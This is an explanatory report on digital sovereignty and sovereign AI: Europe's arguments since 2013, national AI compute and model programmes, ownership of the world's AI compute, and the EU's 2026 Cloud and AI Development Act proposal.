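# Digital sovereignty and sovereign AI: the case for national control of AI capabilities

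## How Europe came to argue for digital sovereignty, 2013 to 2022

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to control, or make its own decisions about, the digital technology it depends on. European Union documents often call the same idea technological sovereignty. Sovereign AI is the narrower policy of placing AI models, computing power, data or infrastructure under full or partial national control. European governments developed the argument in the decade after 2013, when they were worried about surveillance, data and cloud computing. From 2023 governments elsewhere applied it to AI. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from two leading American models for eighteen days, which gave those governments an example to cite.

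The word sovereignty covers both legal authority and practical capacity. Pohle and Thiel explain in *Digital sovereignty* (2020) that in law it means a state's independence from other states and its supreme power within its own territory. Capacity is the ability to carry out what the state decides, and a state can have full legal authority without it. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties fell on foreign firms, some with no American presence. French law still allowed trade with Iran, but French companies depended on a financial network centred on the United States. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, could do little more than protest that America was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

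Capacity in AI varies across the layers of the AI stack, the set of things an AI service rests on: energy, chips, data centres (and the cloud services that rent them out), data, models and applications. Compute means the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Much of it is supplied by a few very large cloud companies called hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A government that owns a model but rents the machines it runs on controls one layer and depends on other parties for the rest.

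### From Snowden to technological sovereignty

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, disclosed how widely the United States and its allies collected the world's communications. Pohle and Thiel find other governments' response slightly paradoxical, because few objected to such concentrated power in itself and many wanted exclusive control over a digital sphere of their own. Deutsche Telekom proposed "Schengen routing", which would have kept traffic between European users on European routes, but the plan never won enough political support. Proposals to store data within national borders spread more widely. Pohle and Thiel note that these often had motives their sponsors seldom stated, including easier access for domestic police and more revenue for local internet companies.

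Strategic autonomy, the EU's aim of being able to act without depending heavily on other powers, began as an idea in defence policy. In December 2013 the European Council (2013), the body of EU heads of government, said a stronger defence industry could enhance Europe's strategic autonomy "and its ability to act with partners". The EU Global Strategy of 2016 adopted strategic autonomy as doctrine, still mainly in a military sense. European leaders began applying the term routinely to technology only towards 2020.

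Microsoft refused to comply with an American warrant for the contents of an email account that it held in a data centre in Ireland, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Before the Court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, and the Court declared the case moot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act*, the act requires technology companies to answer a warrant with any data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. A European ministry that moves its files from Virginia to Frankfurt therefore gains little protection from an American warrant if the same American company runs both sites.

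European critics sometimes overlook the limits of the US CLOUD Act. In *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World*, the US Department of Justice points out that a warrant requires probable cause, a specific target and a judge's approval, and can't be used for bulk collection. Where disclosure would break another country's law, American courts weigh the interests of both states. The Act also covers only disclosure and gives the US government no power to cut off a customer's service. But the department says that a European provider with enough business in the United States may also fall under US jurisdiction, so European ownership reduces exposure to the law without removing it.

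Ursula von der Leyen made technological sovereignty a theme of her European Commission, which took office in December 2019. Blockcast's *Tech-driven change a key priority for new EC president* reproduces a passage in which she wrote that it might be too late to replicate the hyperscalers, but that sovereignty remained possible "in some critical technology areas". A later opinion piece, summarised in Digital Watch's *‘Tech sovereignty’ for Europe*, listed quantum computing, 5G, cybersecurity and AI among the capacities Europe needed for itself. In July 2020 the German government promised to make digital sovereignty a "leitmotiv" of European digital policy.

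China and Russia had already used a similar term, cyber sovereignty, for the state's control over the internet within its borders, including what people may read and say there. Pohle and Thiel trace that idea to governments that saw networked communication as a threat to their political systems. The European argument started from dependence on foreign suppliers and, especially in Germany, also covered individuals' control over their personal data. The two approaches share some tools, however. A rule that keeps an American agency from obtaining files may make it easier for a local agency to get them, so Pohle and Thiel refuse to treat digital sovereignty as a synonym for defending liberal values.

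### Three premises and four aims

Applied to AI, the argument for national control has three premises:

1. Foreign governments or firms can withhold, inspect or alter AI that a country relies on.
2. They may do so against its interests.
3. National control reduces that exposure by enough to justify its cost.

Governments use the argument for four different aims, and each aim leans on the premises differently.

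Security of supply means that hospitals, armies and companies can keep using their AI whatever a foreign supplier decides. The argument for it depends on all three premises, and the danger is that a supplier will withhold access. A domestic data centre full of imported chips may satisfy the third premise only until the chips need replacing.

Legal jurisdiction means that a country's own courts decide who may read its data and which rules bind its systems. A foreign government can bypass those courts without any ill will, because a lawful warrant in an ordinary fraud case is enough. The third premise, that the national provider is really beyond the foreign court's reach, is the difficult one.

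The economic development argument, which is about keeping the jobs, profits and tax revenue from AI at home, does not depend on either of the first two premises. A country could want its own AI industry even if every foreign supplier were perfectly reliable. The argument does depend on showing that the public money spent returns more than it costs, and evidence about spying or sanctions cannot show that. A minister who cites the risk of a cut-off to justify a subsidy for a national chatbot has switched from one aim to another.

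Cultural or democratic self-government concerns who decides how a model handles a country's language, history and political disputes. The relevant power is the power to alter the model, since a company that retrains it changes the answers millions of people receive. The company can cause harm without being hostile if its values differ from the country's. This aim also requires that whoever takes control at home answer to the citizens, since otherwise power only passes from a foreign company to a domestic ministry. The three premises leave this requirement out.

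### How hubs give states power

The theory behind the first two premises comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) describes the world economy as a set of networks, made of nodes (a bank, an internet exchange) and the ties between them. New participants tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. A bank, for example, joins the messaging system other banks use because their use makes it valuable. The operators of busy nodes also learn faster, which attracts still more ties. Eventually a few hubs carry most of the traffic, and leaving one puts a participant at a disadvantage unless everyone else leaves too. Companies build hubs for efficiency and profit, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it for its own purposes.

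Farrell and Newman distinguish two such uses: the panopticon effect, in which the state obtains the information that passes through the hub, and the chokepoint effect, in which it denies others the use of the hub or penalises them for using it. Both require jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic institutions. The United States and its allies had what they needed for both in financial messaging. Farrell and Newman concluded that, over the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for requiring them to cut off other countries. So in 2019, the leading theory of digital dependence supported the fear of surveillance online much better than the fear of being cut off.

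Older liberal theorists such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye were less worried about dependence. They expected it to run in both directions, and lopsided networks to even out as new links formed. Farrell and Newman answer that the important networks have become more centralised, though they exempt commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared network. In AI, advanced chips and large clouds look like network hubs, while open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, look more like those commodities.

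The Iran sanctions are better evidence of whether a state would use such power against friends. Washington was targeting Tehran and accepted the damage to European companies. A state can also benefit from a threat without carrying it out, because a government that fears exclusion may concede before anyone excludes it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a network position for a bargaining advantage.

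Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, linked sovereignty to AI in *AI Nationalism* (2018), five years before the chipmaker Nvidia began to promote "sovereign AI" to governments. Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would disrupt economies, armies and scientific research so much that states would have to act. The essay ranks nine possible measures by how often governments had used them. Funding research was the most common, blocking foreign takeovers was less common, and nationalising companies was the rarest. Hogarth expected governments to use the rarer, harsher measures more often. France had announced in January 2018 that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval.

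Hogarth was mainly concerned about countries other than the United States and China, because those two were home to all seven of the companies then leading in AI. The essay quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who predicted that other countries would become economically dependent on whichever power supplied their software. Hogarth compared this to colonialism. He also warned that nationalism was a dangerous path, and hoped that states would later treat AI as a global public good. His argument explains why governments would seek control of AI, but does much less to show that control would protect them.

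### Early objections

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, attacked the idea of digital sovereignty in *Against Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2019). Mueller argued again in his *Hague keynote sovereignty in cyberspace* (2020) that sovereignty means supreme and exclusive authority. The internet runs on open protocols that anyone may use, and non-governmental bodies administer its names and addresses, so Mueller considers the space it creates a commons like the high seas. A state that wants sovereignty there must either cut its connections and rule a "digital island" or impose its rules on everyone, a dilemma Mueller calls the jurisdictional paradox. One example is the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which binds companies wherever they are. Most American multinationals chose to comply, and an apparent assertion of European sovereignty became nearly a global standard, but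 the same competition to impose rules led to a rupture between the United States and China.

The legal scholar Johannes Thumfart replied to Mueller in a book, and Mueller summarised and rebutted that reply in the Internet Governance Project's *The debate on sovereignty in cyberspace* (2024). Thumfart argues that states construct sovereignty by recognising one another, and that no state has ever had the complete monopoly of force that Mueller's definition assumes. Mueller answers that recognition follows from real control. Mueller accepts that states could impose sovereignty on the internet by technical means, but objects that this would mean losing trade and freedom to communicate.

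Much of this disagreement depends on the word "exclusive". Von der Leyen claimed sovereignty only in some critical areas, and the paradox is a weaker objection to a partial claim. It also applies less strongly to AI than to internet protocols. Chip factories, data centres and closed models have owners, and some government can give those owners orders. Even for the open protocols, Pohle and Thiel report the argument that a few dominant platforms have already made them nearly meaningless. Mueller gives an example of government leverage in his own lecture, where he describes American chip controls on China as an economic blockade. But he concludes that a state that uses such leverage pushes its customers to build their own supply and so wastes its advantage.

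A second group of critics called digital sovereignty a form of protectionism. Pohle and Thiel note that American officials and companies applied the term "protectionism" broadly, even to privacy rules, while Europeans and Canadians preferred narrower definitions that left room for privacy and culture. Indian policymakers in turn accused Western companies of digital colonialism. The charge of protectionism is hardest to answer when the aim is economic development, because the policy is then meant to favour domestic firms. For other aims, the charge can be tested by asking whether a foreign supplier that met the same security and legal requirements could still sell.

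Pohle and Thiel complained that the term "digital sovereignty" was vague. Politicians used it for the self-determination of states, companies and individuals, usually to voice an aspiration and seldom to describe an existing instrument. *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty* adds that this vagueness is part of the appeal, since parties across the political spectrum can read their own priorities into the term. Supporters can fairly say that broad words build coalitions, but the vagueness becomes a problem later, when coalition members have to agree on what to build.

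### Gaia-X

In 2019 Le Maire and the German economy minister, Peter Altmaier, announced Gaia-X, a plan to connect Europe's small and medium-sized cloud companies through a shared standard. Together these companies would offer an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft that respected European data protection rules. Critics whom Pohle and Thiel cite thought the plan overambitious, driven by the state and lacking in real innovation.

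Eleven French and eleven German organisations founded the Gaia-X association, which then admitted American and Chinese hyperscalers as members. Admitting them made some sense, because a standard is more useful when more providers adopt it, and many European firms already kept their data on American clouds. But common technical rules do not change who controls a company, and an American provider that followed them all would still have had to answer a CLOUD Act warrant. The founders wanted both a bigger market for European providers and freedom from foreign jurisdiction, and open membership served neither aim very well. Disputes among the corporate members delayed the work. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, announced its departure in November 2021.

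In November 2022 European providers released the first 176 services that complied with Gaia-X's rules, a smaller result than a European cloud. The Gaia-X association now says that it never set out to compete with the hyperscalers. It awards labels for transparency, portability and European control. The strictest label requires a provider to have its headquarters in the EU, and by November 2025 five providers offered services that carried it. Such a label helps buyers who care about jurisdiction, but it adds no chips or data centres to Europe's supply. The Commission returned to that gap in June 2026, when it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA).

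## National AI programmes and what they bought, 2023 to early 2026

Governments that pursued sovereign AI from 2023 spent mainly on computing hardware, which Gaia-X had not supplied. Nearly half of their computing projects used chips from one American company, Nvidia.

Nvidia had also done more than anyone to popularise the term. In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an AI conference in Paris that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". He made similar remarks at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2024, the month Nvidia launched its sovereignty initiatives. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a review for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls the company a primary driver and beneficiary of the idea. Sovereign AI reportedly accounts for about $30 billion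 of Nvidia's revenue, or 14%. Nvidia has good reason to want governments as customers, because the hyperscalers that buy its chips are now designing their own.

Huang's commercial interest doesn't make his advice wrong, and governments faced other pressures too. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), attributes the surge to rapid AI progress and growing anxiety about dependence. CNAS, a Washington think tank, keeps an index of sovereign AI projects outside the United States and China that have government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and material public investment. The index shows one project in January 2023 and 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 59% of them build infrastructure, 32% build or adapt models and 9% assemble data. The United Arab Emirates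 and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money, though these totals mix announced plans with actual spending.

### Four programmes

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 10,000 crore rupees ($1.14 billion) for shared computing power and for models that work in Indian languages. The IT ministry chose a startup, Sarvam AI, to build the country's first indigenous foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. Sarvam trains mainly on Indian data and promises to process users' speech on Indian servers under Indian law. Its model was shown at the Delhi AI summit in February 2026, and by the middle of the year India had eleven projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. But Meinhardt and colleagues found that all the government-backed companies they examined, including Sarvam, still relied on Nvidia's chip designs, Taiwanese manufacturing, Microsoft's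 cloud or foreign models.

South Korea concentrated on developing its own model. In August 2025 its science ministry began a knockout competition among five teams, with around 200 billion won ($136 million) of support (The Korea Times, 2025). The target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud, one of the favourites, for lack of originality, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Naver had scored well enough to go through, but its entry used the vision encoder (the part that processes images) and weights of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to VentureSquare, a Korean startup news site.

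The originality rule applied only to the model. SK Telecom, one of the three teams still competing, trained a 519-billion-parameter model from scratch and released the weights for anyone to use, but CNAS records that the training used as many as 1,536 Nvidia chips. The OECD describes a separate purchase in which the ministry spent about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 advanced processors and put Korean cloud companies in charge of them. Korea therefore controls the model and the operator but imports the hardware.

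In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic previewed a far stronger model, Claude Mythos, and Korean officials concluded that their competition was too small. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a new programme worth 4.7 trillion won that aims to match the best Chinese open models. Of this, 3.9 trillion won (83%) would pay for 10,000 Nvidia processors. The older competition continues with a narrower focus on industrial uses, and the ministry expects to pick two finalists in February 2027. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the older competition still has a purpose. He told Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, that companies and public bodies will probably prefer the frontier model if it succeeds.

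Switzerland set itself a smaller task. Its two federal technology universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, along with its weights, training data and code. The wider research programme receives about 20 million francs of public money for 2025 to 2028, plus time on a public supercomputer that runs on Nvidia chips. Apertus performs well below frontier models, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta. For this one narrow job, a weaker general model is good enough and confidentiality is worth paying for.

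Abu Dhabi bought a cloud system that keeps government data in the emirate but relies mostly on American technology. CNAS lists the Sovereign AI Cloud at $3.54 billion and describes it as operational. It has more than 4,000 Nvidia processors. The American company Oracle runs the cloud, and the local company G42 provides the underlying infrastructure.

### Sovereignty as a product

Meinhardt and colleagues examined what suppliers sell as sovereignty. They collected public information on the flagship sovereignty initiatives of five dominant American companies with wide international reach (Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI). They based inclusion on marketing, so an Nvidia site counted only if the company or an official partner called it an "AI factory", a ready-made data centre for AI work. By that definition, they found 25 countries with AI factories that Nvidia had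 led or supported as of June 2026. The method suits a study of sales claims, but it leaves out ordinary data centres that may give a country just as much control.

The review sorts sovereign clouds into three types, and they differ mainly in who operates them.

| Type of cloud | Operator | Protection offered | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cloud with added controls, such as Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | The hyperscaler | Data stays in the country; customers can hold their own encryption keys | American orders still bind the operator |
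| Partner-run cloud, such as France's S3NS (Google technology) and Bleu (Microsoft technology) | A local company | Local law governs the operator, which makes foreign data demands harder to enforce | The underlying technology still comes from the hyperscaler |
| Disconnected cloud, such as Google Distributed Cloud | Security-cleared local staff | Service can continue if the supplier cuts its connection | Some systems may be less isolated than their sellers suggest |

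Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between the types. Staff who live in the EU run it, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so it has weaker legal protection than a partner-run cloud. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that American jurisdiction still applies.

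Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI adapts its closed models to local languages and helps to finance data centres that run them, but partner governments don't own the models and can't inspect or retrain them. Britain was also exposed to the company's own decisions. The government had promised its Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million, but a much larger private project, Stargate UK, depended on OpenAI, which shelved it in 2026 without any order from Washington.

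The review concludes that these products often shift dependence rather than end it. They keep records in the country and give some local developers their first access to advanced chips. But a government that builds everything on Nvidia's software would have to rewrite a lot of code to switch, and the most viable alternatives are also American. The Stanford institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the review's four authors is a consultant to Google. The review's criticism of those companies' products goes against that financial interest, but its advice that governments accept some dependence on the companies is consistent with it.

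### The dispute over the International Criminal Court's email

In 2025 it became a practical question whether a supplier would cut off a customer in a friendly country. In February the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

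In both versions of events, Khan lost his account after the sanctions, but it remains unclear whether Microsoft made the decision or the court did, to protect the rest of its service. Either way, an American measure affected someone inside a European-based institution through an American supplier. This gives some support to the second premise, that foreign powers may act against a country's interests, but the support is limited because the target was one named person and the court as a whole kept its service. Sanctions law does, however, provide part of what Farrell and Newman thought the United States lacked in 2019, a legal means of making internet companies refuse a customer. The court responded later in 2025 by deciding to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German package.

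### Who owns and operates the world's compute

How far such measures could reach depends on who controls the computing hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch tracks chip purchases and measures each chip's processing speed relative to Nvidia's H100. The dataset misses some owners, and this comparison does not account for how well each chip suits a particular job.

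Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, researchers associated with Oxford University, studied where AI computing hardware is located and which countries' companies run it. Their census covers nine large public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) and found AI chips in 132 of them, in 33 countries. If sovereignty requires domestic ownership as well as domestic location, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have it. That result partly reflects the sample, which leaves out small national providers.

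Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, looked beyond the big cloud providers to 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects described as serving AI, the American share of value was 56%. Confirmed domestic operators had 11% of total value.

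Who operates compute matters because a government can claim authority over its own companies wherever they work. The United States hosts about 54% of world compute. If American companies run 48% of the remaining 46%, the US government has some legal claim over about 76% of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

Richardson and colleagues call this a rough estimate. They used investment value as a proxy for computing capacity, could not identify an operator for 36% of that value, and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before many of the national programmes had begun. Sparse reporting from China probably inflates the American share. A legal claim also gives control only if the company cooperates and the claim is enforced. Still, the estimate points to a power that export controls on future chip sales lack, since orders to an operator can affect chips that a country installed years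 ago.

### One data centre, four shocks

Suppose a health ministry has a data centre in its own country. The chips are American, and a hyperscaler's management software assigns work to them and checks who may log in. The ministry has adapted an open-weight model to the national language, and hospitals use it to summarise patient records. For difficult cases, the hospitals send questions to a more capable foreign model over the internet.

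A chip export ban would leave all of this running at first. The ministry would have trouble when chips failed or demand grew, because it could no longer buy more, and it might also lose technical support. A ban does the most harm before the first delivery. For example, American controls on Nvidia chips significantly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

If the hyperscaler suspended its cloud service, software that needs regular permission from the company's servers might immediately lock staff out of working machines. The chips and the model would still be in the building, so engineers could reinstall everything with open-source tools if they had kept their own copies and practised the switch. A disconnected version of the software should keep running, though without updates.

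Losing the foreign model service would affect only difficult cases. Hospitals could send those to the local model and accept worse answers. Nobody can recall weights the ministry has already downloaded, but the developer can decline to publish the next version.

Whether a foreign legal demand could expose patient data depends on who can access the records. Under the CLOUD Act, the data centre's location gives little protection if the hyperscaler administers the system. If a local company runs the system and only the ministry holds the encryption keys, the hyperscaler has little or no readable data to hand over.

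In this example, the suspension and the legal demand both affect the management software, which the ministry could replace without buying another chip. National programmes focus instead on infrastructure such as data centres and access to compute, which accounted for 80% of new projects in the CNAS index in the first half of 2026.

The example also shows why many governments like open-weight models. Most national model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open model, usually Meta's Llama, which CNAS found in 14 of 25 cases. Projects in six countries now use Chinese base models, which were largely absent before 2025. Nobody can remotely withdraw or alter a downloaded model, which answers part of the first premise. But the model still has whatever its developer trained into it, and users can't tell from the weights alone what was in the training data. A government that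 worries about foreign values in its models therefore has a reason to train from scratch, as Switzerland did. About 40% of national model projects now do so, though all of them lag far behind frontier models.

### Full control, partial control and their costs

In February 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels published *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, the fullest case against self-sufficiency. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) argue that control of the full AI stack is structurally infeasible for almost any country. Besides the layers of the stack, AI needs minerals, networks and skilled people, and a few countries or companies dominate several of these inputs. A state that controlled one layer would still face a chokepoint at the next. Even the United States relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from abroad.

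They recommend managed interdependence, which means accepting foreign suppliers while limiting what any one of them can withhold or dictate. A government would list its dependencies layer by layer and decide which it can realistically reduce. It would then spread its purchases over several suppliers and partners, and use contracts and technical standards to make switching easier. For the health ministry, that could mean a contract that lets it take its data and model elsewhere, and software that runs on more than one brand of chip.

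The infeasibility argument is convincing, but few governments are attempting what it rules out. CNAS finds almost no country building the full stack, and 40% of the countries in its index have a single project. The advice to diversify also has a gap. A ministry that divides its work between Microsoft and Google is better protected against the failure or bad temper of either company, but an order from Washington could bind both. Diversification against a government requires suppliers in another jurisdiction, and at the level of advanced chips there are very few. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among Brookings's donors, and so is TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer.)

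Tanner and colleagues make a stronger case about waste. Domestic systems may perform worse than foreign ones, go underused, or protect local companies from competition without making anyone safer. About 12% of the projects that Richardson and colleagues studied had reported serious setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers. In Korea, Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University has warned the government against paying twice for datasets and other resources in its two parallel programmes. Data centres also use electricity, water and land, and Dutch projects have repeatedly run into environmental rules. When a government moves its computing home, some of that burden only shifts between countries, but the total grows if several countries each build capacity that sits idle much of the time.

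Defenders of national programmes can accept nearly all of this and still argue for partial control. A country doesn't need to control the whole AI stack to keep hospital records searchable during a dispute, or to offer public services in a language that foreign developers neglect. Ticino's translation model is useful even though it doesn't compete with the best American systems.

Partial control may also improve a government's bargaining position. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes a deliberately minimal hardware reserve, mainly computing power that countries pool. The reasoning is that a supplier can ignore a government's rules if the government has no fallback. With a reserve, the government could enforce its rules and manage without the supplier if it left, at least for a while. The reserve would probably contain American chips, so it would protect better against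 a sudden suspension than against an export ban lasting many years.

How much protection a country gets for its money then depends on what it wants its reserve capacity to do. Keeping a list of essential services running may need only modest capacity, and a government can test whether it has enough by switching off the foreign service for a day. If the aim is to match the leading models, the capacity needed has no set limit. Korea's new programme will cost more than twenty times the initial support for its model competition, and its planners must still guess how good the leading models will be by the time the programme produces results.

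## Europe's 2026 proposals and the American suspension of two AI models

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a package of laws and strategies for technological sovereignty. Nine days later the United States ordered an American company to stop foreigners from using its newest AI models. The Commission had designed its main bill to address a somewhat different danger, the loss of cloud services, and the bill's sovereignty rules do not cover AI models themselves.

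### From the Draghi report to the June package

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, reported to the Commission on Europe's weak competitiveness. He thought it was too late to build rivals to the largest American clouds, but wanted the EU to keep a foothold where sovereignty mattered most, such as in security and encryption. The EuroStack proposal of early 2025 went further. Its supporters wanted European suppliers at every layer of the AI stack, at a cost of about €300 billion over ten years, and asked public bodies to buy from them. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 concentrated on computing capacity, including AI gigafactories, which are very large sites for training advanced models.

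The June package contains two bills, CADA and the Chips Act 2.0, along with strategies for open-source software and for digital technology in energy. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), von der Leyen argues that Europe should not depend on others for the technology that keeps its hospitals running.

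The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) gives the market figures behind that worry. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign hyperscalers hold more than 70%. The bill has two separate objectives, to make European industry more competitive and to make the single market more resilient. The market figures are relevant to both, but a low market share is not in itself a security risk, and a risk of disruption does not show that subsidies for European companies will pay off.

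### How CADA grades cloud services

CADA would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the criteria, which become stricter at each level.

| Level | Main requirements | Who checks | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU company; equipment and customer data in the EU unless the buyer asks otherwise | The provider itself | Yes, with one condition about its home country's laws |
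| 2 | Staff also in the EU; cybersecurity certificate; audits of security-relevant foreign software | Independent auditor | Yes, with safeguards against foreign interference |
| 3 | Staff who are EU citizens | Independent auditor | Only if the Commission recognises its home country |
| 4 | Highest cybersecurity certificate; no foreign control over the software's development | Independent auditor | No |

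Level 1 excludes only providers whose home country requires them to report software flaws to the authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited. An American hyperscaler could meet this standard while remaining subject to the CLOUD Act.

At level 2, that hyperscaler would have to show that it had prevented foreign authorities from reading customer data or disrupting the service, and that its owners could not make it enforce foreign sanctions that have no basis in European law. For level 3, the Commission would have to recognise the United States as a whole. A country can be recognised only if its market is open to European cloud companies and the EU has decided that it protects personal data adequately. It must also have no measures that compel providers to disrupt their services or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.

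Hardware lies outside the criteria, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia chips.

Public bodies that buy cloud services for their own use would need at least level 1. For activities that affect public order, in fields such as health, energy, justice and defence, each government would assess the risks and choose level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule a choice it considered inadequate. The purchasing rules do not cover publicly controlled utility companies, according to the law firm Eubelius, so a state-owned electricity supplier might not have to meet a requirement that applies to the energy ministry. Private companies in critical sectors may make similar assessments, and the Commission could later require them to do so.

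Public bodies could also buy an ungraded service if no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if a graded service cost disproportionately more.

The bill counts remote access to an AI system as a cloud service, but not the system itself or its underlying model. An auditor would therefore check who runs the servers and where they store users' questions, but apparently not who trained the model.

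For AI systems, the bill relies on a mild preference. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to give some credit for European added value, such as technology developed in the EU. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, so an American bidder with none of those points could still beat a European bidder with all of them by scoring more than 15 points higher on the other criteria.

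### Targets and public money

Most of the large sums in the package are investments that the Commission hopes to attract. The largest, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), is €200 billion for data centres by 2036. Semiconductors would get an extra €120 billion, and cloud computing, AI and gigafactories would share €100 billion. Open-source software would receive €2 billion over seven years. According to the news service Agence Europe, the semiconductor figure combines public and private money and includes around €30 billion for an advanced chip factory.

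These totals don't show what taxpayers would pay. CADA allows its research projects to draw on existing EU programmes and allows governments to subsidise selected data centres, but it doesn't set a budget for either. In the budget summary of the bill's explanatory memorandum, the Commission requests 25 full-time staff, 15 of whom it would transfer from other work. The open-source funding is also small compared with what the EU spends on proprietary American IT. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, cites a Commission estimate of €264 billion a year for that spending. The planned €2 billion comes to about a thousandth of that each year.

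Results from the first Chips Act give some reason for caution. It has attracted €52 billion in public and private commitments to manufacturing, Science|Business reports, but Intel scrapped a planned €30 billion factory in Germany and the EU will almost certainly miss its target of a 20% market share. The new act, which addresses the hardware CADA leaves out, would give chips made in Europe preferential access to public contracts, according to Agence Europe. But even a successful chip factory would leave European AI developers dependent on Nvidia's designs unless a European rival appeared.

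The Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity, from 12 gigawatts (Belfer Center, 2026) to 36 or more. Governments would designate zones where developers could get a permit within twelve months. Hyperscalers could build there too, which would bring more computing power to Europe without putting it under European control.

In April 2025 the Commission planned for public-private partnerships to build up to five gigafactories, and hoped to raise €20 billion for them. The gigafactories were still at the planning stage in late 2026.

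CADA was still a proposal in December 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must agree on a text, and either can amend it. The EU institutions aim to finish work on the Chips Act 2.0 in the second quarter of 2027. If CADA entered into force at about the same time, governments would have until mid-2028 to assess their risks, and public bodies might have until mid-2029 to change providers.

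### Loopholes or protectionism

European cloud companies object that CADA leaves loopholes for the hyperscalers, and the text partly supports them. The European Commission writes that "sovereign" versions of foreign clouds do not solve the central problem, because the provider is still subject to foreign law. Yet an American-owned provider could qualify for level 2 with enough documented safeguards, and it would choose and pay its own auditor.

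The bill contains checks on this. It bars auditors who have recently done related work for the provider or whose fee depends on the result. The national authority where the provider is based reviews the evidence, other countries can object, and the Commission settles disputes. Much would still depend on how strictly auditors read the requirement to prevent foreign interference. Customer-held encryption keys can protect stored data, but no contract can release an American parent company from American sanctions law. A strict auditor might therefore fail every American-owned provider, while a lenient one might pass them all.

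Other critics think the rules go too far. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that the higher levels may leave public bodies with fewer suppliers and would make certification a condition of market access. Covington expects some public bodies to postpone moving to the cloud until they know which level applies to them. Two countries could also set different levels for the same activity. Covington's clients include multinationals that such rules would affect, but its worry about delay is reasonable because governments would have a year to decide.

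This argument began well before CADA. *Building Resilience?*, from the trade policy think tank ECIPE, criticized a draft EU cybersecurity certificate for cloud services that would have reserved its highest grade for companies headquartered in the EU. The EU never adopted the certificate. CADA includes a similar ownership test but limits it mainly to public purchasing.

The Commission answers that most public services would not need the highest levels and that world trade rules allow exceptions to protect public order. It expects cheaper IT systems and faster purchasing to offset the compliance costs for public bodies. If those savings did not appear, the exception for disproportionate cost would limit the damage.

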